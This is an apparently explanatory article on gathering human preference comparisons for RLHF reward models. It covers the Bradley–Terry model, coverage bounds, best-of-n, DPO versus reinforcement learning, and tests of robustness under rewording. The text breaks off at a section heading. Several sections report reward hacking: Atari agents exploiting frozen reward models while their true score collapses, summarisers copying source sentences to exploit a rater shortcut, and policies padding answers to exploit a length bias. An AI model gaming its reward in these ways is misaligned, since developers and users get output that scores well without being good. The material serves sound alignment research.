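# Collecting Human Preference Data for Reward Models: Coverage, Raters and the Choice of Comparisons

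## What preference data are and how a reward model learns from them

Preference data are records of people's choices between the outputs of an AI system. Usually, a person called a rater reads a prompt and two responses from a language model and marks the better one. The prompt, the two responses and the mark together make up a comparison. Developers use thousands of comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to score how good any response to a prompt is. They then use these scores to train the language model that writes the responses, which researchers call the policy. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

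### Why developers ask for choices

Reinforcement learning adjusts a system so that its behaviour earns more of some numerical reward. In a board game, the rules supply the reward by determining who wins, but there is no comparable rule for a good summary or a helpful answer. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, attribute this difficulty to the user having only an implicit understanding of the task's purpose. They proposed learning what to achieve from people's feedback and leaving how to achieve it to reinforcement learning. This approach is useful only if judging an outcome is easier than producing it, which they assume is true for many tasks but not all. They give yes-or-no questions as an exception, though the assumption holds if the user also wants an explanation of the answer.

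ROUGE, a formula for text quality, scores a summary by its word overlap with a summary that a person wrote. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) compared ROUGE scores with raters' preferences. On pairs of summaries from a model that had only imitated human examples, ROUGE agreed with the raters about 57% of the time. On pairs from a model trained with human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance, so ROUGE stopped being informative at about the point where the summaries became good. The learned reward models still agreed with raters on 62% of those pairs.

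Raters could score each response out of ten instead of choosing between two. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. When they removed human inconsistency by having a program supply exact scores, learning from comparisons still worked much better on simulated robot tasks, but neither method was consistently better on Atari video games. The main reason to use comparisons is therefore that people find it easier to give them consistently, though on some tasks they are also better for learning.

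### From prompts to a trained policy

InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, is the best-documented early example of the full pipeline. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes each stage.

The team assembled about 33,000 training prompts for the reward model. Some came from customers using earlier versions of the language model, and the raters wrote the rest. The team removed near-duplicates and took at most 200 prompts per customer.

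**Responses.** Developers sample several responses for each prompt. For InstructGPT, most came from models trained only to imitate human demonstrations, and some came from policies already trained against a reward model. Stiennon and colleagues used a wider mix, which included summaries written by humans and summaries generated by the current policy and various baseline systems.

About 40 contractors ranked the responses, four to nine at a time, because reading a prompt once and ranking many responses takes less time than rereading it for every pair. A ranking of K responses yields K(K−1)/2 comparisons, so four responses give 6 and nine give 36. These 36 are much less informative than 36 comparisons on separate prompts. Shuffling them into the dataset as if they were independent made the reward model overfit in a single pass. Keeping all the comparisons from one prompt together fixed the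 problem.

A reward model is usually a language model whose final layer, which predicts the next word, has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. The network already represents a good deal about the text, so it only has to learn from the comparisons which features people favour.

**Use of the score.** In policy training, the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (for InstructGPT, one named PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers generally subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

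$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, π is the policy being trained, π_start is the model it started as, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy's responses close to those that raters labelled. Without it, the policy produces responses unlike the labelled ones (distribution shift), which makes the scores unreliable. Training then keeps pushing the score up after true quality has stopped rising (over-optimisation).

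Best-of-n is the simpler way to use a reward model. The developer draws n responses to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the top one, without changing the policy. Direct preference optimisation trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it needs the same data and makes the same assumption about how raters choose.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Comparisons contain no scores for the reward model to copy, so something has to connect the two. That link is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It takes the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B to depend only on the gap between their rewards:

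$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players estimates the chance that one beats the other.

Training looks for the rewards that make the raters' recorded choices most probable. With n comparisons, in which y_w is the response the rater chose and y_l the one passed over, the loss to minimise is

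$$\text{loss}(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i})-r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

Some values make this concrete.

| Reward gap | Chance that a rater picks the higher-scored response | Loss if the rater does | Loss if the rater picks the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.01 | 5.01 |

Each comparison pushes the chosen response's reward up and the other's down, with a force equal to one minus the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice. If the rewards differ by 1 and the rater chooses the higher-reward response, the force is 0.27. If they differ by 2 and the rater chooses the lower-reward response, the force is 0.88. Suppose 73% of raters prefer A, and A's reward is 1 higher than B's. The majority widens this gap with a total force of 0.73 × 0.27, and the minority narrows it with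 an equal force of 0.27 × 0.73, so the gap stays at 1. Disagreement among raters therefore determines the size of the gap, and unanimous raters would widen it indefinitely if nothing else limited it.

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Scores of 5 and 4 for two poems about a goldfish fit the data as well as scores of −2 and −3. A developer could add 100 to the score of every response to the goldfish prompt and subtract 7 from the score of every response to a question about tax, and no predicted choice would change. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) state formally in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that pairwise data identify only reward differences. The zero point is therefore a convention, and Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting their scores so that the raters' own demonstrations averaged 0.

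The comparisons don't determine where zero lies on the reward scale for a given prompt. This doesn't affect best-of-n, which ranks responses to a single prompt, but it undermines any rule of the form "show the user nothing that scores below zero". Winning a comparison also doesn't make a response good. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, that both responses may be wrong and that a model can still learn from the choice between them.

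The Bradley–Terry model also makes assumptions that people may not satisfy. It assumes that gaps between scores add up, so if raters prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, they should prefer A to C 88% of the time. Lambert objects in a 2026 lecture, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, that real preferences can be circular, shift with the framing of the question and change during labelling. The model also assigns almost no probability to a rater's mistake when the gap is large, although tired people misclick on easy questions too. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability of either choice at 95%.

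### Two kinds of uncertainty

A reward model that gives two responses equal scores predicts that each has a 50% chance of being preferred. It might do so for two different reasons, which call for different remedies.

Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the thing itself. In the standard example, someone who knows that a coin is fair and has watched it land a thousand times still cannot predict the next toss. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. Someone may be just as unsure whether the corner shop opens on Sundays, but can find out by reading the sign on the door. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) defines epistemic uncertainty as the kind we can hope to reduce by collecting more data.

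A reward model can predict a 50% chance that raters will prefer one answer to another for two different reasons. If the answers are equally charming poems about goldfish, raters will split however many of them the developer asks, and the uncertainty is aleatoric. If the answers are about maritime law and no labelled comparison touched on law, the uncertainty is epistemic, and a few good labels could remove much of it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), an introduction to the subject, notes that learning algorithms usually do not distinguish the two sources, but a collector has to distinguish them when deciding how to use the next thousand labels.

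The headline figures make it hard to tell how much of each kind of error remains. Ouyang and colleagues report that their raters agreed 72.6% of the time. Their reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters who had supplied training data, and 69.6% of the choices of raters who had not. A reward model may be able to exceed the agreement rate, because that rate compares one noisy answer with another, whereas a perfect model would predict the majority's answer every time. If raters answer independently, 72.6% agreement is compatible with a best possible accuracy anywhere from 73% (some pairs unanimous, the rest split evenly) to 84% (every pair dividing raters in the same proportion). So some of the error may well be epistemic. Stiennon and colleagues did find that more labels helped, though slowly, with each doubling from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons raising accuracy by about 1.1%.

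### Early history, 2017 to 2022

Learning from comparisons predates today's language models. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. Raters watched pairs of video clips one to two seconds long and picked the better behaviour. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 of these choices, which took raters less than an hour to make. It is far from clear how to write a reward for backflips by hand.

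Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to text, using the language model GPT-2. Raters picked the best of four continuations. For writing in a cheerful or descriptive style, 5,000 of these choices were enough, and raters preferred the result to the original model's text 86% of the time. Summarisation used 60,000 choices and worked less well. The policies became what the team called "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the source. Copying is a safe way to be accurate, and some raters apparently checked for it as a quick test of accuracy, so the reward model learned this shortcut along with the raters' other preferences.

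Stiennon and colleagues responded in 2020 by working much more closely with their raters, and published 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Raters preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size trained only to imitate human-written summaries. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from summaries to whatever customers typed. Raters preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues described the result as alignment to a particular group, mostly their raters and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

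### What human comparisons are for in 2026

Developers now have several other sources of reward. The cleanest is an automatic check of correctness, which suits mathematics and code. Developers can also use these checks to build comparisons, by pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one. A second source is AI-written labels. In Constitutional AI, a language model produces the preference data from a list of principles that people wrote. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes this method among other ways of getting more from limited human supervision. A third source is rubrics, which list explicit criteria for a response. A judge model assesses the response against each criterion and combines the results into a score.

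Human comparisons remain the natural tool when there is no right answer to check against. Lambert's examples are which poem is better, which explanation is clearer and which tone is kinder. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) observes that even when a task has a known solution, that solution does not determine how much style or length should count.

Comparisons are still used alongside rubrics. *C2* (2026) notes that most rubric methods rely on criteria from human annotators or proprietary models, and largely assume that the criteria are correct. Labelled pairs can be used to test them. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) generates five candidate rubrics for each pair and checks whether each one supports the original preference. If people supplied those preferences, their comparisons are used to check the rubric instead of serving as the direct training signal.

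*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) deals with AI agents that operate a computer and must repair damage. A language model and a human rater can apply the same rubric to a recovery plan and still weigh its criteria differently from one situation to the next. A reward model trained on the raters' choices can learn the raters' weights without anyone having to write them down.

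People's choices between responses are used to evaluate models as well as to train them. Companies show users two responses side by side in their products, and Arena, a firm that grew out of a public site for comparing chatbots, reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within roughly eight months of offering such tests to businesses, according to Lambert's lecture.

Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is not publicly known, and that much of the spending on human data other than preferences now goes to writing prompts and to tasks at the limit of what models can do. Human comparisons are expensive. Lambert treats a contract of about $500,000 as a smaller one and expects the buyer to discard much of the early batches.

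### The decisions a collector faces

Anyone who pays for comparisons has to settle these questions, roughly in this order:

1. How much of the space of possible responses must the labels cover before the reward model's scores deserve trust?
2. Which prompts and responses should raters see, and when does a changed policy call for new labels?
3. What exactly should the question ask, on what answer scale, and under what working conditions?
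4. Who should answer it, and is an expert worth the extra cost?
5. What help do raters need with outputs that they cannot fully check?
6. Which comparisons would reduce the reward model's epistemic uncertainty most?
7. Which rater should receive each of those comparisons?
8. What tests should the labels and the reward model pass before anyone trains a policy on them?

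## How coverage of the output space limits a learned reward

A reward model may be accurate on the responses raters labelled and still be badly wrong about the responses the policy produces later. An inequality bounds its average error on those later responses using only its error on the labelled data and a measure of how far the policy has moved from those data.

### A bound on the policy's reward error

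Take a single prompt. Let μ(y) be the share of the labelled responses that are y, and π(y) the share of the policy's responses that are y. The reward model's error on y, written e(y), is its score minus the true reward. The policy's average error is then

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,e(y)=\sum_y \mu(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,e(y)$$

The right-hand side is an average over the labelled data, in which an error counts for more if the policy produces that response more often than the data contain it. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares, so

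$$\Big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]\Big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\!\left[\left(\tfrac{\pi}{\mu}\right)^2\right]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[e^2]}\;=\;\sqrt{1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\mu)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[e^2]}$$

The chi-squared divergence, χ²(π‖μ), is the sum of (π(y) − μ(y))²/μ(y) over all responses y. It is 0 when the policy matches the data distribution, grows quickly when the policy favours responses that are rare in the data, and is infinite if the policy can produce a response that the data could not contain. Tang, Chen and He (2026) prove this bound for RLHF in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* and call the multiplier a coverage coefficient.

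Suppose there are only three possible responses. A and B each make up 49% of the labelled data, and C makes up 2%. Training then moves the policy to 10% A, 10% B and 80% C. The root-mean-square error on the labelled data is 0.1. The calculation is

$$1+\chi^2=\frac{0.1^2}{0.49}+\frac{0.1^2}{0.49}+\frac{0.8^2}{0.02}\approx 32.04$$

The square root is 5.66, so the policy's average error is at most about 0.57. Almost all of the 32.04 comes from C.

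How close the policy gets to this limit depends on which responses the reward model scores incorrectly. The labelled error is 0.1 in every row of this table.

| Where the error lies | Error on those responses | Policy's average error |
|---|---|---|
| Equally on A, B and C | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Only on A | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Only on C | 0.71 | 0.57 |

A developer who knows only the labelled error can't tell these cases apart, and testing the reward model on more comparisons from the same source helps very little. If both responses in each comparison are drawn at random from the data, only about 4% of comparisons compare C with A or B, so the reward model could get all of them wrong and lose less than 4 percentage points of accuracy.

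### The multiplier for best-of-n

The divergence is hard to calculate for a policy that reinforcement learning has changed. For best-of-n there is an exact formula, provided that the labelled responses came from the same policy as the n draws. Rank all possible responses by the reward model's score, and let u be the fraction that score lower than a given response. For a single draw, u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The best of n draws falls below u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is nuⁿ⁻¹. Since a single draw has density 1, this is also the ratio π/μ. Squaring it and averaging gives

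$$1+\chi^2=\int_0^1 n^2u^{2n-2}\,du=\frac{n^2}{2n-1}$$

The derivation assumes that no two responses tie. Ties can only lower the multiplier.

The last column of the next table gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the more common measure of how far a policy has moved. It is the log ratio in the penalty term from the previous section, averaged over the policy's own responses. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n−1)/n.

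| n | Multiplier | Largest average error if the labelled error is 0.1 | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| 16 | 2.9 | 0.29 | 1.8 |
| 64 | 5.7 | 0.57 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 22.4 | 2.24 | 5.9 |

For large n, the multiplier is close to √(n/2). Quadrupling n therefore doubles it, and a developer who wants the same guarantee has to halve the labelled error. Halving it with more labels alone would probably be expensive, since Stiennon and colleagues gained only about 1.1% in accuracy each time they doubled their comparisons. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, no error can exceed 1, so with a labelled error of 0.1 the bound is uninformative from about n = 200.

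Best-of-n comes close to the bound when the reward model's errors are mostly overestimates of the responses it scores highest. This is plausible because a response is more likely to score highest if the reward model overestimates it.

### Changed prompts and changed responses

So far the prompt has stayed fixed, but users may also ask different questions from those in the labelled data. Tang and colleagues show that the full multiplier is at most the product of a prompt factor and a response factor:

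$$\sqrt{1+\chi^2(\rho\,\|\,\rho_{\text{label}})}\;\times\;\sup_x\sqrt{1+\chi^2\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\mu(\cdot\mid x)\big)}$$

Here ρ_label is the distribution of labelled prompts, ρ is the distribution of prompts in use, and "sup" means the largest value over all prompts.

Suppose that 10% of the labelled prompts concern law, but half of users' questions do. The prompt factor is √(0.5²/0.9 + 0.5²/0.1), or about 1.67. If the developer also uses best-of-16, the response factor is 2.87 and the product is about 4.8, so an error of 0.1 on the labelled data could grow to 0.48. Labelling legal prompts in proportion to their use would bring the prompt factor down to 1. The response factor would stay at 2.87 unless raters also labelled more of the high-scoring responses that best-of-16 selects.

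The split makes the bound looser because the worst-covered prompt determines the response factor. If a policy has changed drastically on one rare type of question, its response factor is large for all questions.

### Which policies the data have to cover

The bound applies to one policy at a time, and a developer doesn't know before training which policy will result. Theorists have therefore asked how many policies the data must cover before a learning method can guarantee a good result. They measure coverage with concentrability coefficients.

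The least demanding requirement is single-policy concentrability, under which the data only have to cover one target policy that the developer would be happy to match. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, defined a version for comparisons. Write Δ*(y, y′) for the true difference in reward between two responses and Δ_r(y, y′) for the difference according to a candidate reward function r. The coefficient is

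$$C=\max\left\{0,\;\sup_{r}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{target}},\;y'\sim\mu_{\text{ref}}}\big[\Delta^*(y,y')-\Delta_r(y,y')\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{labelled pairs}}\big[(\Delta^*(y,y')-\Delta_r(y,y'))^2\big]}}\right\}$$

The coefficient is the largest ratio of two errors among all the reward functions the model could have learned. The numerator is a reward function's error when it compares the target policy with a reference distribution μ_ref, which is usually one of the sources of the labelled responses. The denominator is its error on the pairs that raters labelled. Only differences in reward appear in the ratio, so the arbitrary zero point of the reward scale doesn't affect it.

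In the three-response example, the target is the shifted policy and the reference is the labelled data. If the reward model could have learned any function, the coefficient is √(χ²/2), or about 3.9. It can be much smaller if the reward model could only have learned functions from a restricted set.

Covering one good policy is enough only for a pessimistic learner, which values each policy at the lowest reward consistent with the comparisons. Suppose the data contain many careful answers to a medical question and almost no reckless ones. A pessimistic learner avoids the reckless answers because their reward could be very low. An ordinary learner relies on its best estimate of the reward, so overestimating a single reckless answer is enough to mislead it. But Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Importance of Online Data* that the pessimistic algorithm of Zhan and colleagues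 is computationally intractable and hard to scale to language models.

Song and colleagues compare two methods that developers use: reinforcement learning against a reward model, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model. They show that DPO needs global coverage, which means that no possible policy produces any response more than some constant C times as often as the starting model does. The starting model must therefore give every possible response, including nonsense, a probability of at least 1/C. Reinforcement learning needs only partial coverage, where the same limit applies only to policies within a certain KL divergence of the starting model.

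Their argument again uses three responses, A, B and C. The starting model produces only A and B, so raters never see C. DPO's loss on a comparison of A with B depends on the ratio of their probabilities. A policy with 60% A and 40% B therefore has the same loss as one with 6% A, 4% B and 90% C, so the data provides no basis for choosing the first policy, which is the sensible one.

Song and colleagues strengthen the result by showing that it holds even if DPO also gets the zero point of the reward nearly right. DPO treats β log(π(y)/π_start(y)) as the reward of response y. Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy underestimates the rewards of A and B by 0.1 each. Both probabilities shrink to e⁻¹, or 37%, of their correct values, and the remaining 63% of the probability goes to C. The starting model never produces C, so the policy's KL divergence from it is infinite, and the policy scores minus infinity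 on the objective that DPO is meant to maximise.

In reinforcement learning, the KL penalty applies to responses the policy generates during training. Producing C even occasionally would incur an infinite penalty, which only an infinite reward could offset. If the reward model's scores stay between −R and R, as they do when developers clip them, the KL divergence is at most 2R/β and partial coverage is enough. This method is "online" only in that the policy keeps generating responses, and the human labels can stay fixed.

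The guarantee for reinforcement learning is much weaker in practice than it sounds. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the KL divergence could reach 20, and the policy could produce some responses e²⁰ (almost 500 million) times as often as the starting model. So the theorem is more useful for comparing the two methods than for guaranteeing how well either works.

Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, object that the argument against DPO relies on events whose probability approaches zero. They construct a different three-response example, with rewards between 0 and 1. More than half of the labelled data cover the best response, but a poor response appears only once. If its reward is 1 lower than its rival's, the Bradley–Terry model still gives it a 27% chance of winning that comparison. They prove that DPO and several related methods can then lose more than 0.15 in reward, with probability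 at least about 10%. Staying close to the starting model doesn't prevent this. A good response that appears once and loses can also damage an initially good model.

Song and colleagues found some experimental support for the mechanism they describe. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO with an added KL penalty on the policy's own unlabelled responses. Compared with DPO alone, this reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5%, without new human labels. The method still did worse than full reinforcement learning, and Song and colleagues concede that coverage may not explain all of the difference.

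### What happens when a policy pursues the score

In an early demonstration, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) trained reward models and game-playing agents together on nine games. As each agent improved, an annotator (usually a program with access to the true score) compared new clips of its play, up to 6,800 pairs in total. The team then froze the reward models and used them to train new agents from scratch.

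The frozen models were not significantly better in any game, although they had already learned from all the labels. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye* the new agents did much worse. Their predicted reward rose steeply while their true score collapsed, because they had found behaviour that the reward model wrongly scored highly. The team found persistent exploitation of this kind only with frozen models. When the reward model and agent trained together, the annotator could mark such behaviour down as soon as it became common.

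Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this kind of failure grows in language models. Human judgements at every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

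The gold reward first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants α and β depend on the method, the reward model's size and the amount of data. This β is unrelated to the penalty strength. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

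Noise in the reward model does not explain the fall in true reward. Suppose the reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true reward. Choosing responses with higher scores then raises the true reward, on average, by 80% of the increase in score. This holds however far the selection goes, so noise alone would never make the policy worse. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to the reward model's failures on responses outside its training distribution. They infer this from the shape of the curves and did not test it separately.

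The loss in their best-of-n curve also grows much more slowly than in the worst case. The loss term is β × KL, so it grows linearly with KL divergence, while the multiplier in the coverage bound grows exponentially and reaches about 173 at n = 60,000. The bound is a good reason for developers to worry about distant responses, but it poorly predicts how much reward an ordinary policy will lose.

Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less over-optimisation. Quadrupling the number of comparisons improved the result substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times made no difference. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty worked no better than stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues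 warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

The problem persists without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the measure of true quality and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted DPO and similar methods.

Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a policy may move by a KL divergence of at most K, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons, the gain over the starting policy is at most

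$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. With this information, the policy can at most pick the best of them. The best of m normal draws lies roughly σ√(2 log m) above the average, which sets a ceiling on the gain. Once K reaches about log(pM), moving the policy further adds nothing and risks over-optimisation. Even if every response is relevant, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 40%.

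To test this, they had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them, and applied best-of-n with n up to 8,192. For the smallest reward model, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 99.0% for a curve in log M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. √(log M) had a clearer advantage in the noise-free results for the larger reward models.

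Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons on each, so the smallest set covered 2 prompts and the largest 1,000. The results are therefore at least as much about wider prompt coverage as about the number of labels. The experiment also used simulated raters and trained no policies, and they list human preferences and policy training as future work.

### Tests on shifted and reworded inputs

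Researchers can also change the inputs and see whether the reward model still picks the better response. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a 2025 survey, reports one such experiment by other researchers. Accuracy was 72.3% on prompts and responses like those in training, 70.3% after translating the prompts into other languages, and 65.7% after replacing some words in the responses with random ones. Random guessing gives 50%, so replacing words removed about 30% of the reward model's advantage over chance, and translation removed about 9%. This suggests that changing the responses reduced accuracy more than changing the prompts, though inserting random words is a cruder change than translation.

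Random words may actually make a response worse. *reWordBench* (2025) avoids this problem by altering inputs in ways that preserve their meaning or at least the correct ranking. Leading reward models of the time lost substantial accuracy, and some fell well below 50% on certain alterations. Accuracy below 50% is worse than guessing, so these models' preferences must have reversed systematically. In one example, changing a few words flipped the choice of a 27-billion-parameter model that ranked among the best on a standard benchmark. Training reward models to give paraphrases similar scores made them more robust, including to other kinds of alteration.

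*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests models that score recordings of robots on how well the robot followed an instruction. When researchers reworded the instruction from a different perspective, the results from some general-purpose models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, switched between failure and success on more than half of the recordings. Models trained specifically to give rewards were considerably more stable, and size alone did not make a model stable. The finding that accuracy and stability are separate properties probably applies to language reward models too, but the numbers don't, because the tested models judge a robot's success rather than compare two texts.

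Whether an input counts as shifted depends on the training data. In the experiments in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), mathematics problems are a change of domain for a reward model trained on general chat, but only a change of wording for one trained on other mathematics problems. A benchmark score therefore can't establish that a reward model is robust in general. To interpret the score, the developer has to know how the benchmark differs from the model's training data.

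### Generalisation through features

One objection to counting responses in this way is that it is far too strict a test of coverage. Almost no long response appears twice, yet reward models regularly work on new ones. Neural networks learn features such as politeness, length or correct arithmetic, and a new response may combine features that the labelled data cover well, so coverage of features should matter rather than coverage of exact strings.

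Song and colleagues give an example in which a reward model correctly ranks a response that raters never compared. Each response has two numerical features. A is (1, 0), B is (½, ½) and C is (0, 1). The true reward is a weighted sum of these features, and raters compare only A and B. With weights of 1 and 10, the rewards are 1 for A, 5.5 for B and 10 for C. (The printed example has the weights the other way round, which would make A the best response.) The features change by the same amount from A to B as from B to C, so a reward model that learns the first difference in reward also predicts the second. It therefore ranks C highest without any labels on C.

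The concentrability coefficient measures this coverage. If every reward function is possible, a policy that always produces C has an infinite coefficient, because the data never contain C. If the reward must be a weighted sum of the two features and the labelled pairs come at random from A and B, the coefficient is about 2.1.

Song and colleagues tested the effect in a simulation with 100 responses and 16 features, where the labelled pairs covered only 50 of them. Both DPO and reinforcement learning raised the probability of the best response, which was not among the 50 labelled responses. In a second simulation with no shared features, DPO moved probability towards unlabelled responses whose rewards could be arbitrarily bad.

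The objection is correct, but only if the reward depends on the features in the same way outside the labelled range as inside it. Gao and colleagues describe how this fails for length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length itself. It then keeps rewarding longer answers after the extra words have stopped helping, and they report that optimised policies wrote very long answers where a short one would have been preferable. The same kind of extrapolation correctly identified C, and a developer cannot tell from the labels on A and B whether it will succeed or fail.

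The rewording tests also make the objection less reassuring. A paraphrase barely changes the features that matter to a rater. If it still reverses a reward model's ranking of two responses, the model's score depends partly on other features, and the data have to cover those as well. Feature coverage is therefore the better concept, but it is harder to measure because nobody has a list of the features a large network uses.

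### What the bounds leave out

Tang and colleagues note that the labelled error in the bound typically cannot be observed from comparisons, because raters record their choices and not the true rewards behind them. Accuracy on held-out comparisons is only a substitute for it. The error must also be averaged over everything the data source could have produced, so a reward model that has memorised its training comparisons can fit them perfectly and still have a large error.

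The bound concerns averages, which can hide rare failures. A reward model that overestimates one response in a thousand by 10 and is exact on the rest has an average error of 0.01. Positive and negative errors can also cancel out. The bound doesn't identify the responses with the largest errors, so developers need other tools for that, such as disagreement within an ensemble.

Better coverage brings the reward model closer to the raters' judgements, but those judgements may be wrong. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their experiments, since raters may choose a response that only appears to be what they want. If raters consistently prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, a reward model that reproduces this preference on every possible response has zero error when measured against their labels.

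## Choosing prompts and responses, and collecting again as the model changes

To limit distribution shift, a collector needs prompts that resemble what users will ask and responses that resemble what the policy will write. The responses are harder to match because training keeps changing the policy.

### Where prompts come from

Raters can write the prompts themselves. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked crowdworkers to chat with Anthropic's language models about any topic or task. At each turn the worker wrote a message, read two replies and chose one, and the conversation continued from the chosen reply. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

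In this format, the rater's choices shape the later prompts. For the harmlessness data, workers tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful reply, which made the conversations more harmful. The data included examples of replies to avoid but, after the first turn, few examples of good replies to harmful requests. Many early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything even slightly sensitive, such as advising therapy whenever a user sounded displeased. Bai and colleagues recommend that raters mostly choose the better reply instead.

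Prompts can also come from records of real use, like the customer requests used for InstructGPT. These show what people actually ask for, but only people who already use the system. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a public preference dataset from Meta that combines two sources of prompts. Some came from a fixed list, so that many raters answered the same question and their disagreements could be seen. Raters wrote the others, which brought the data closer to everyday use.

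Lambert asks whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the responses, since that person may reward a model for agreeing with them. Splitting the two jobs makes long conversations impractical, because someone has to choose a reply before the conversation can continue.

Public datasets contain few long conversations and little data in languages other than English. *Llama 2* (Touvron and colleagues, 2023) compares Meta's own preference data with seven open datasets. Five contained only single exchanges, while Meta's conversations averaged 3.9 turns. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's public dataset has no non-English comparisons, and that such comparisons make up 1% of PRISM, a later dataset designed for diversity.

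### Which models should write the responses

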